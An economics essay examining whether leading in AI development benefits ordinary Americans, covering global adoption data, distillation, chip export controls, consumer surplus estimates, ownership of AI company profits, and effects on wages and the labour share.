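The United States does better in data on how much people use AI. Anthropic (2026) studied about a million conversations with its assistant Claude from November 2025. The United States had the most use, followed by India, Japan, Britain and South Korea, according to *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). India accounted for 5.8% of use, according to Anthropic, but much of that came from a small part of its population.

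In an edition from September 2025, Anthropic adjusted for population by dividing each country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people. Israel came first with a score of 7, meaning that its people used Claude seven times as much as its working-age population would suggest. Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea followed, and the United States was sixth with 3.6. These figures cover only Claude, which is popular with programmers and unavailable in China. Even so, on both measures, several countries that import their AI use it more than the United States does.

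### How AI crosses borders

The simplest way for foreigners to get the technology is to subscribe to it. The United Arab Emirates could become the heaviest user in Microsoft's ranking largely by buying access to models made elsewhere, along with years of spending on fast internet and digital training.

Open-weight models reach people American companies don't serve. According to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a free chatbot and released its model under a licence that lets anyone use it. DeepSeek has been most popular in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where the main American services are mostly unavailable. Its use has also surged in Africa, helped by partnerships with firms such as Huawei.

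Falling prices bring AI within reach of poorer users. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, something that costs $20 today would cost about $1.54 in a year. A family that earns a tenth as much as another would wait about 11 months for the same AI to cost the same share of its income as it costs the richer family today. This assumes that companies pass on the whole saving, but they often keep subscription prices the same and improve what subscribers get.

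Both products and ideas spread abroad. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. American companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing the model's size or how it was built. Chinese developers now publish some of the most detailed accounts of their methods, which American laboratories can learn from.

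Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a follower acquire some of a leader's knowledge even when the leader publishes nothing. DeepSeek openly demonstrated distillation in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to improve much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

A company that is behind in AI can save a lot of money through distillation. In a podcast episode by Patterson and Mallaby, *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, the economic writer Sebastian Mallaby says American companies pay people with doctorates in subjects such as materials science to help train their models. A Chinese company can then distill much of that expertise by questioning the finished model. He puts American companies' capital spending on AI this year at $700 to $800 billion, compared with a little over $150 billion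 in China plus perhaps $60 billion from its government, but thinks distillation makes the real gap smaller. He also wonders whether distillation might be as hard to stop as DVD piracy.

However, distillation doesn't provide the chips needed to train a large model or run it for millions of customers. A developer that relied entirely on distillation would also have nobody to copy once it caught up. Some of China's progress must come from other sources, including Chinese laboratories' own published research.

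### What keeps people from using it

The leading country can deliberately slow the spread of AI. American controls on advanced chips are meant mainly to limit Chinese developers' ability to train new models, but they also affect ordinary users, because running a model takes chips too. Even a free open-weight model is of little use to a hospital that has no suitable computer and can't rent one.

In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have extended export controls by limiting sales of advanced chips to most of the world, including friendly countries such as Switzerland and Poland. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. A country that depends on a foreign supplier might lose access, which is one of the better reasons for wanting to lead. But restricting foreigners' access does not improve the AI that the leading country's own citizens use.

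Companies add their own restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China or Russia, and developers have withheld a few models from the public in every country for security reasons. Determined users can often get around a national block, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to rely on a workaround.

In poorer countries, the obstacles are usually more basic, such as a lack of internet access or digital skills. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of people in what Microsoft calls the Global North used AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. About 90% of people in the North use the internet, but only 66% in the South. Among people who are online, AI use works out to about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, so the gap narrows from 12 percentage points to seven. About 70% of people in the North have digital skills, compared with 48% in the South.

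A lack of skills also limits AI use by companies in rich countries. The European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 firms in late 2025 and found that 27% did not use AI, 33% used it infrequently and only 7% used it significantly. The most common barrier was a lack of AI skills, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *AI's Economic Winners*, which concludes that using AI is "fairly independent" of developing it.

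Even skilled staff may not raise a company's output much. Mallaby gives the example of programmers who write code twice as fast while their organisation becomes only about 1.1 times as productive, because managers still take as long to approve each product. This would happen if writing code took about 18% of the time needed to release a product. A newer model that doubled the programmers' speed again would save less than another tenth of the original time, so the company would gain more by shortening its approvals.

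### Is it better to use a technology than to invent it?

Amar Bhidé argued in *The Venturesome Economy* (2008) that Americans should worry much less about where inventions come from. He distinguished high-level knowledge, such as a scientific principle, from the practical knowledge needed to turn it into a product and fit it to a particular customer's needs. Scientists can easily share a paper across borders, but installing a new accounting system takes months of work with the people who will use it, so much of that work, and much of its benefit, stays near the customer. Tim Berners-Lee, a British scientist, invented the World Wide Web in Switzerland, yet American businesses were among the first to use it extensively.

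On this view, more research in China or India is good for Americans because it gives them more inventions to use. Bhidé thought the United States had a particular advantage in its "venturesome" consumers, people and businesses willing to try products before anyone knows how well they work. His main evidence was interviews with the heads of about a hundred companies backed by venture capital. They were well placed to describe how a new product finds customers, but nearly all of them worked in the United States, so they could not show that customers elsewhere were more timid. Microsoft's ranking suggests that people in more than 20 countries have been at least as willing as Americans to try AI.

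In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that how widely a country spreads a general-purpose technology matters more to its rise as a great power than whether it dominates new, fast-growing industries, the explanation many historians give. A general-purpose technology is one that can improve many industries, as electricity did. Spreading it takes many ordinary engineers and technicians, not just a few brilliant inventors. Ding tests the idea on three industrial revolutions.

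Ding attributes Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution less to its dominance of cotton than to the spread of iron machinery through many trades. Britain had plenty of mechanics who could build, adapt and repair the machinery, while France had excellent scientists but fewer such mechanics.

In Ding's example from the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, especially synthetic dyes. The United States was behind Europe in much of science but became the world's leading economy. Its factories had adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts on a large scale, and its colleges had trained many mechanical engineers.

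The last case is Japan, whose companies led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding attributes this to computers spreading faster through the American economy and to American universities training far more software engineers.

These three cases have other possible explanations. The United States also had abundant land and minerals, a huge internal market and millions of immigrants. Japan's property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and its working-age population soon began to shrink. Britain in the first case and the United States in the last were also major inventors of the technologies they spread, so those cases don't cleanly separate the effects of inventing a technology from the effects of using it. The American rise in the late nineteenth century is the best test, because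 the country relied heavily on European science.

Ding is also explaining why nations become powerful, but workers in a powerful nation aren't necessarily better off than workers in neighbouring countries, as British wages during the Industrial Revolution show. And AI might not depend on trained engineers as earlier technologies did. If a small business can ask an AI agent to install its own software, a shortage of technicians will matter less.

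People who accept Ding's theory disagree about which country it favours today. Ding has written that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it does much better on measures of innovation than on measures of how widely it uses new technology. But *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) cites Ding and argues that China may be years ahead in putting AI to use. It points to 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and to DeepSeek's presence in 260 hospitals. These counts show where AI has been installed, but not how much doctors rely on it or whether patients get better treatment. China may well be ahead in ports and factories while ordinary office workers elsewhere use AI more.

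### Who needs the best model?

A delay of a few months matters only to people who would use the newest model for something an older one can't do. The Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks there are few such people. *Who’ll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026) reports that Furman compares improving models to a car whose top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour. A racing driver cares about the difference, but to most people anything above 100 is irrelevant. Furman expects the very best model to matter for cybersecurity, military intelligence and some cutting-edge research, while everyone else can increasingly get by with a far worse one.

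If Furman is right, earlier estimates of the benefit of leading are much too high. With AI adding 1% a year to incomes, a three-month lead was estimated to be worth about $150 a year to a household in Arden, on the assumption that the whole gain depended on having the newest models. If only a tenth of the gain depends on them, the lead is worth about $15 a year.

There are good reasons to doubt the comparison with cars, though. Most people have no use for a 500-mile-an-hour car because roads are too short and crowded, but it is less obvious what would limit the use of better AI. Small differences in reliability also matter more in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task about 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete it about 13% of the time. That difference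 might matter a great deal to a small business that wants AI to do its accounts without supervision.

Some people also need a better model than their rivals have. An AI model that was good enough for a lawyer last year may not be now if the other side has a newer one. And a patient who has never used AI could benefit when a researcher in any country uses the best model to find a drug.

Furman's argument seems strongest for everyday tasks such as drafting letters, translating and answering questions, which older models already do well. These are also the uses an ordinary household is most likely to notice. His argument is weaker for long tasks that AI does alone, but older models improve at these too, and once a model can do accounts reliably, the next one has less to add.

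### Do Americans get AI earlier, cheaper or better suited to them?

Americans have often got new AI products earlier than people in other rich countries. The table gives the month each of four well-known products became available.

| Product | United States | Britain | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | November 2022 | November 2022 | November 2022 |
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | March 2023 | July 2023 | February 2024 |
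| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | July 2023 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 | December 2024 |

The United States was always first or joint first, and some of the delays elsewhere were longer than the current American lead over China. But the delays seem to have depended more on local rules than on where the company was based. Google postponed Bard in the European Union after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns, while Britain got Bard and Claude on the same day as the United States.

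Americans might not have to wait either if a foreign company led. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and a week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Several American states then banned it from government devices, so the main obstacles to using it came from American authorities.

A head start could have lasting effects if people get better at using AI with practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that people who have used Claude for longer get better results, though this may partly be because keen or skilled people signed up first. Early access doesn't guarantee early use. A much larger share of French people than Americans now use AI, even though the French got access to Claude's website ten months later. They had ChatGPT throughout that time.

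Americans don't generally pay less either. Developers who build products on the leading models usually pay the same dollar price wherever they are, and consumers in poorer countries sometimes pay less. In August 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India for 399 rupees a month, or less than $5. It became available in the US in January 2026, for $8 a month. Relative to income, AI is still much cheaper for Americans. A $20 monthly subscription takes 0.4% of a $60,000 household income but 4% of a $6,000 one. That advantage comes from higher incomes, so Americans would have it even if they used imported models.

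Language has given Americans a clearer advantage. In Microsoft's comparison of models on a general-knowledge test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March 2023, scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese. By August 2024 the gap had narrowed to nine percentage points, and on a harder test GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. Microsoft thinks these improvements help explain why AI use has risen quickly in Japan and South Korea.

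English speakers in Ireland and Australia had the same language advantage as Americans, though neither country made any of the leading models. People who speak smaller languages may still get worse answers, and a domestic developer could have more reason than an American one to fix that. A model can also work well in a country's language but lack information about its tax rules or the forms its hospitals use. Adapting AI to these is mostly local work, and a company in Seoul or Warsaw can do it with an American or Chinese model.

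## How is the value split between users, firms and shareholders, at home and abroad?

People abroad can usually use American AI as soon as Americans can, so the leading country's main extra benefit is the profit from selling it. How much that profit benefits an ordinary citizen depends on how much of AI's value the companies keep and who owns them.

### How much innovators usually keep

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that almost all the rest went to their customers through lower prices.

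In his model, an invention lowers the cost of making something, and the inventor keeps part of the saving by charging more than the new cost. Suppose translating a document costs $10, and an invention cuts that to $5. If the inventor keeps 7% of the saving, the price falls to $5.35. The inventor earns 35 cents and the customer saves $4.65.

Nordhaus arrived at 7% by comparing profit margins with productivity growth in American business outside farming. If innovators kept most of the value they created, margins should have been much wider when productivity grew quickly, but they were only slightly wider. Eight versions of the comparison gave initial shares of about 6% to 10%.

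The inventor's share then shrinks as patents expire and rivals copy the invention or improve on it. Nordhaus assumed that it decays by 20% a year, so that 7% at the start becomes about 2.6% after five years and less than 1% after ten. Customers meanwhile go on benefiting. To compare the two, he discounted future gains by 10% a year and assumed that the economy grows by 3%, so each further year of waiting reduces what a gain is worth today by about 7%. If the benefits of the invention never end, the inventor's share of their total value is

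7% × 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.20) ≈ 1.8%

Nordhaus doesn't set out his final sum, but his 2.2% is close to this, and his other estimates range from 1.3% to 3.3%.

Nordhaus assumed the 20% decay rate, based on how long companies pay to renew their patents, because he could not separate the initial share from the rate of decay in his data. His estimate also counts only profits above a normal return, so a company that earns just a normal return on its research counts as capturing nothing. It compares American profits with American productivity, although some of that productivity came from foreign inventions and some American inventions helped people abroad. Nordhaus could not tell whether this made the estimate too high or too low. The 2.2% figure is also an average, and drug companies appear to keep a substantial part of the value of a new drug while the patent lasts.

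The data also stop in 2001, before the largest internet companies became so profitable. Nordhaus expected such companies to find it especially hard to keep profits, because information is cheap to copy. He calculated that faster innovation should have raised the value of their shares by $5.8 trillion if they kept about 90% of the value they created, but by only $410 billion if they kept 7%. The actual rise between 1995 and 2000 was close to the higher figure. Share prices did collapse after 2000, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft later earned enormous profits.

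American companies in general now pass more of their output to their owners than they did then. Andrew Atkeson says in the American Economic Association's *Understanding the US net foreign asset position* (2025) that workers' share of corporate output has fallen by 8 to 10 percentage points, mostly to the benefit of owners. He leaves open whether monopoly power or new technology is the cause. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that American companies' average markup over cost had risen from 21% in 1980 to 61%, though other economists dispute the size of the increase. If market power has grown that much, recent innovators probably keep more than 2.2%.

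For AI, how long a company's advantage lasts matters as much as the price it can charge at first. The table applies the same formula to three cases.

| Case | Share of value kept at first | Average life of the extra profit | Share of total value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's typical innovation | 7% | 5 years | 1.8% |
| AI model that rivals soon match | 50% | 6 months | 1.7% |
| AI service that customers find hard to leave | 50% | 20 years | 29% |

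A company that kept half the value of a new model for six months would end up with a share no larger than that of Nordhaus's typical innovator. But the formula counts all future benefits as the inventor's contribution. If a rival would have released an equally good model six months later, the first company only brought the benefits forward by six months, and it may have kept half the value of those six months. A company's share of the value its lead adds can therefore be much larger than its share of the value AI adds.

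### What users get

The best-known estimates of consumer surplus from AI come from surveys that ask Americans how much they would have to be paid to give it up. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered each person a random amount between $1 and $500 to go without all AI tools for a month. They estimated the average value of a month's access from the share of people who accepted each amount.

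| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest figure, $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the average value per user had fallen slightly.

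These totals are far larger than what consumers pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue at $14.2 billion in 2025. For 2024, Collis compared a surplus of $97 billion with about $7 billion of American revenue and concluded that consumers received about 93% of the gains. Companies kept less than the remaining 7%, because they had to cover their costs from that revenue. Investors are in effect paying for part of the surplus by funding free services. Users could lose some of it if companies raised prices or cut back the free versions.

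The median is a better guide than the average to what an ordinary citizen gains. Access to AI is worth about $1,500 a year to users on average, but half of them would give it up for about $138 a year or less. A minority who value AI very highly account for most of the total, and 12% of people refused to give it up even for $500 a month. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be only about $16 billion a year. All these figures rest on what people say in an online survey, and they leave out any harm to users, such as losing a skill or a job.

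The survey questions are also about losing every AI tool, including foreign ones. Measuring the benefit of leading would require asking people how much money they would accept to use a model a few months older. If a tenth of the median user's $138 depended on having the newest models, that user would accept about $14 a year.

Even that may be too high, because users seem to find the leading tools similar. The average person in the March survey used 2.6 of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in the value that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude users got from AI, and no significant gain in that value from using several tools.

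Most users of AI live outside the United States. Microsoft's figures imply that Americans made up about 7% of the world's working-age users in the second quarter of 2026, though many of the others use Chinese services. Revenue is much more concentrated in the United States. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from abroad, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a report on the company's stock market filing. Foreigners therefore seem to account for a larger share of AI use than of the payments for it.

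Less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from subscriptions. Most came from businesses and developers, whose gains the consumer surveys don't measure. A company in any country that saves money by using AI may keep the savings, pay its staff more or lower its prices.

### Will AI companies earn lasting profits?

Foreign customers make the leading country richer only if they pay more than the service costs to provide. So far, competition has kept that margin modest at Anthropic, one of the most successful companies. It had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a third of the revenue still came from abroad at the same margin, foreign sales earned operating profit at a rate of about $2.5 billion a year. That is about $19 for each American household, before tax and any share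 that goes to foreign shareholders.

The economist Jason Furman expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce. The Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn’t have been more wrong* summarises his reasons: customers can switch easily, open models limit what closed ones can charge, and costs keep falling. A business that has built its software around one model may take longer to switch than someone choosing between chatbots, but rivals have a strong reason to make switching easy.

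Investors are betting on much larger profits. Anthropic's closing price on November 19, its first day of trading, valued the company at just below $1.8 trillion, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). That is about 240 times its adjusted operating profit at the third quarter's rate. The price makes sense if Anthropic's sales and margins rise a great deal, perhaps because its best models can do long or valuable tasks that cheaper ones can't. Investors had similar hopes for internet companies in 2000, and over a longer period they were right about a few of them but wrong about most.

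Chipmakers have already earned clear rents. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia made a net profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion. No company could sustain that margin if its customers had an equally good alternative. Cheaper AI can also help chipmakers, because people use more of it and that requires more chips. But Nvidia faces competition from AMD, which sells rival processors, and from Google and Amazon, which design their own.

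Cloud companies also stand to earn money whichever laboratory has the best model. When Anthropic filed to go public, it owed Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, against revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The cloud companies also collect fees on sales through their marketplaces, which accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*).

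These payments are not all profit, because the cloud companies must build data centres and fill them with chips that soon lose value. Some of the money also came from the suppliers themselves. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and AMD, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic plans to spend much of what it raised on computing. If its customers don't eventually cover the cost, the suppliers will have helped to pay for their own sales.

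The evidence for lasting rents is stronger for chips, and probably for cloud services, than for models. Rents from chips and cloud services depend only partly on a lead in models. If a French laboratory made the best model next year, it might well train the model on Nvidia's chips and sell it through Amazon's cloud. Americans would lose the profits from the leading model but keep much of the profit from chips and cloud services. South Korea and Taiwan would also continue to earn money from memory and chip manufacturing.

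### Who owns the profits

Shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom, according to Federal Reserve data in Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports that 58% of families held shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, in the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the latest with results for individual families. Gallup also found that 58% of adults owned shares in April 2026, according to an article on the website of the radio station KBEW 98 Country.

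However, the richest 10% of households own more than 87% of the shares and mutual funds that households hold. This Federal Reserve figure comes from an April 2026 Yahoo Finance article, which a forum user, marcus, reposted as *Richest 1% Has More Than The 90% At The Bottom, In USA*. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that the top 1% held 31.7% of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the Second World War. It attributes the recent rise mainly to three years of strong stock market gains.

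Foreigners also own a large part of American business. Atkeson puts their share of corporate equity at about 40%, counting both listed shares and the American subsidiaries of foreign companies.

If AI added $100 billion a year to American companies' after-tax profits and ownership followed these averages, foreigners would receive $40 billion and Americans $60 billion. The richest tenth of American households would get about $52 billion of the American share, or almost $4,000 each. The other 119 million households would share less than $8 billion, or about $66 each. The true figure is somewhat higher than $66 because the Federal Reserve counts workplace pensions separately, but even twice as much would be only about $130 a year. If Anthropic's $2.5 billion of foreign profit were divided in the same way, these 119 million households would get less than $2 each.

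Ownership of the AI laboratories doesn't match the averages. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic's IPO?* (Varghese, 2026) reports that the company's founders together hold about $139 billion of its stock. Until November, people with ordinary savings could own a piece of Anthropic mainly through Amazon and Google. They did gain that way, since Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in a single quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

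Anthropic also has many foreign owners. Singapore's state investment fund GIC is one of its largest investors. According to GIC (2026), others that invested in May 2026 include Singapore's Temasek, Abu Dhabi's MGX, the Scottish firm Baillie Gifford, and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix. Foreigners also own part of Anthropic through Amazon and Google. If they owned 40% of those two companies, they would indirectly own about 11% of Anthropic. The actual share is probably lower, because the 40% average includes subsidiaries that foreign companies own outright.

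Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, and Japan's SoftBank had about 11% by the end of that year. Chinese companies have foreign owners too. Prosus, a Dutch-listed company with a South African parent, owned almost a quarter of Tencent in 2024.

Foreign shareholders usually paid for their stakes, and their money helped build the companies, but they have much less say in running them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. Household income depends on who receives an AI company's profits, though a government may care a great deal about who controls the company.

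### When American shares rise, foreigners gain too

The boom in American share prices has greatly increased what the United States owes the rest of the world. *The End of Privilege* (Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri, 2025) finds that the US net foreign asset position fell sharply after 2007, reaching minus 60% of GDP by the third quarter of 2023. This position is the value of what Americans own abroad minus the value of what foreigners own in the United States. The paper attributes the fall mainly to American share prices rising much more than foreign ones, rather than to the usual explanation, heavy borrowing to pay for imports.

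If foreigners own $40 of a company worth $100 and its value doubles, their stake becomes worth $80 without any new money crossing the border. In slides from 2021, Atkeson and colleagues estimated that American companies had gained value equal to 150% of GDP. Foreigners then held about 30% of the shares, so their gain was about 45% of American GDP.

Americans owned most of those shares and became much richer on paper. Yet Atkeson and colleagues calculate that rising share values had a "quite negative" effect on the welfare of a representative American household. This result depends on where the extra profits came from, not on inequality, because a representative household is defined as one that gets the average share of everything.

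Suppose a company pays its American workers $100 less and its profits rise by $100. If Americans owned the whole company, the country would break even, because shareholders would gain what workers lost. If foreigners own 40%, Americans receive only $60 of the extra profit, so the country is $40 worse off, and the ordinary citizen loses more than the average American.

How AI profits affect Americans depends on where the profits come from. If an American company earns an extra $100 from customers in Germany, Americans gain $60 and no American worker loses anything. If the company earns it by selling software that replaces American workers, the calculation is closer to Atkeson's, unless those workers find equally good jobs or prices fall. An American lead could therefore raise share prices and still leave the average American worse off. The study's data end before most of the AI boom, so they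 don't show which of these is happening.

Americans also own shares abroad, and gained when Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers' shares rose.

### A Norwegian and an American household

Norway has none of the leading AI labs, but its people own a great deal of the AI industry through a state fund built on oil revenue. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on September 30, 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.4 trillion, or $420,000 for each of Norway's 5.7 million people. About 70% of the fund, or $294,000 per person, is in shares.

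An American household near the middle has much less. In 2022, the median holding was $12,600 among share-owning families in the lower half of incomes, and about $52,000 among all share-owning families. American share prices have nearly doubled since, which would raise these amounts to about $24,000 and $99,000 if the families neither bought nor sold.

The table assumes that companies making AI models, chips or cloud services make up a third of an American household's shares, roughly their weight in the American stock market. It assumes a fifth for the Norwegian fund, which invests more outside the United States.

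| | One Norwegian, through the fund | American household, lower figure | American household, higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | $294,000 | $24,000 | $99,000 |
| AI-related shares | $59,000 | $8,000 | $33,000 |

The Norwegian figure is per person, while the average American household has 2.5 people. Even if AI made up only a tenth of the fund's shares, each Norwegian would have $29,000 in AI shares.

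But Norwegians can't sell their part of the fund or borrow against it, while Americans can sell shares they own. The Norwegian government normally spends only about 3% of the fund's value a year, so the AI-related shares support roughly $1,800 of annual public spending per person. The comparison also leaves out Norwegians' private savings, traditional American pensions that promise a fixed income, and the taxes and wages that AI companies pay in the United States.

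These holdings also don't measure what either country has gained from AI. Norway could have bought other assets with its oil money, so its gain is only the extra return that AI shares earned over those assets. The fund as a whole made $184 billion in the first half of 2026, helped by its shares in Nvidia and Apple (McIntyre, 2026, *Norway Made $184 Billion In First Half*). That is about $32,000 for every Norwegian. It then lost more than $30 billion in the third quarter, mostly because of its bonds (The Jakarta Post, 2026, *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter*).

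Norwegians also have more to lose if the American lead disappears. If foreign rivals caught up and AI-related shares fell by half, each Norwegian's part of the fund would lose about $29,000, while the American household would lose between $4,000 and $17,000.

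## What does the lead do to residents' jobs, wages and bills?

Most American households own too few shares to gain much from AI companies' profits, so the lead affects them mainly through their pay, bills and public services. AI changes work in every country that adopts it. Developing AI models creates jobs for researchers, engineers and sales staff, mostly near the companies' offices. A country can also host data centres without developing any models. Ireland has no frontier laboratory, but data centres used 22% of its electricity in 2024.

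### Losing work to AI from anywhere

In an interview on Conversable Economist (2026), the labour economist David Autor explains that employers pay people for expertise, which loses much of its value when a machine can do the same work. A translator in Madrid can lose work to an American model as easily as one in Chicago can.

So far these losses barely show in national statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review that Federal Reserve staff mostly completed in June, describes the effects on the labour market as "small and somewhat mixed". The staff see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the change is still to come. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

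The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses data from ADP, which handles payrolls for millions of Americans. The paper compares occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with occupations in which it can do little. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older people in the same occupations held up. The comparison allows for each firm's good and bad years, but AI may not be the only cause, because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back on beginners when interest rates rose in 2022.

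If using AI causes the losses, they should also appear in countries that import it. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found in 2025 that British firms whose staff did work highly exposed to AI cut junior jobs by about 6% relative to other firms. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official pay records and found that, two years after ChatGPT appeared, chatbots had not changed pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations by more than about 2%. The European studies disagree about as much as the American ones, and neither suggests that living in the leading country makes much difference. A lead could bring American job losses forward by a few months, but only if companies released their models at home first.

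### The falling labour share

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. Each percentage point is worth roughly $2,000 a year per worker.

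Most of the decline happened before generative AI existed. On another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, labour's share was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). It has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 is only a little below that range (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

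The recent part of the fall in the labor share also looks like earlier ones. In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026) found that a shift toward industries that pay out little of their income in wages made a similar contribution to the fall as in earlier periods. That contribution should have been larger if AI companies' profits were driving the fall. Audoly told S&P Global (2026) that the share seems to be falling "across all industries". AI could still be responsible if employers everywhere were using it to hold down pay, but few of them use it intensively. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) links the decline to a productivity boom in which output has grown faster than wages, and Carollo and colleagues think that boom mostly began before generative AI spread.

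The labour share is also a poor measure of how a lead affects workers. Suppose a country earns $1,000 and workers get $500 of it. If its AI companies earn another $20 abroad and pay it all to shareholders, the labour share falls from 50% to 49%, though every worker is paid as much as before. If companies instead replace workers who earned $10 with AI and keep the money as profit, the share also falls to 49%, but workers have lost $10. A successful lead would lower the share by raising profits from abroad, while replacing workers could lower it whichever country the AI came from.

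Long (2026) objects in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* that wages are only one part of national income. That is a fair point about a retired couple with investments, but the other parts do little for people who live mainly on wages.

### How companies share a lead's profits with their staff

Companies with something valuable that rivals lack pass part of the profit to employees. The best evidence is *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), in which Patrick Kline, Neviana Petkova, Heidi Williams and Owen Zidar linked American patent applications to tax records. They compared companies whose applications the patent office initially allowed with similar companies whose applications it initially rejected. The two groups had followed similar trends before the decision, so a later gap in pay probably came from the patent.

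Workers received about 30 cents of every extra dollar that a valuable patent brought in. Those who had been at the company since it applied for the patent received roughly twice that share. The gains went mainly to men and to people in the top half of the company's pay range, and new recruits' pay didn't change. The paper's explanation is that experienced staff are expensive to replace, so the company pays them more to stay.

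If AI companies share profits in the same way, an extra $1 billion from a lead would bring their staff about $300 million, but few ordinary citizens would receive any of it. The study mostly covers companies applying for their first patent, and an AI laboratory competing for a few famous researchers might share more with them and less with its other staff. Many cleaners and guards at large companies are employed by contractors, so they don't share in those companies' profits. Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder found in 2017 that when German companies outsourced such jobs, the workers' wages fell by about 10 to 15%.

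### Jobs and rents around the companies

Well-paid engineers spend money locally, which creates work for people who don't own shares in an AI company. In *The New Geography of Jobs* (2012), the economist Enrico Moretti estimated that each new high-technology job in an American city leads to about five more jobs there over ten years, two of them for professionals such as doctors and three for people such as waiters and shop assistants. He based the estimate on a comparison of growth in 320 metropolitan areas.

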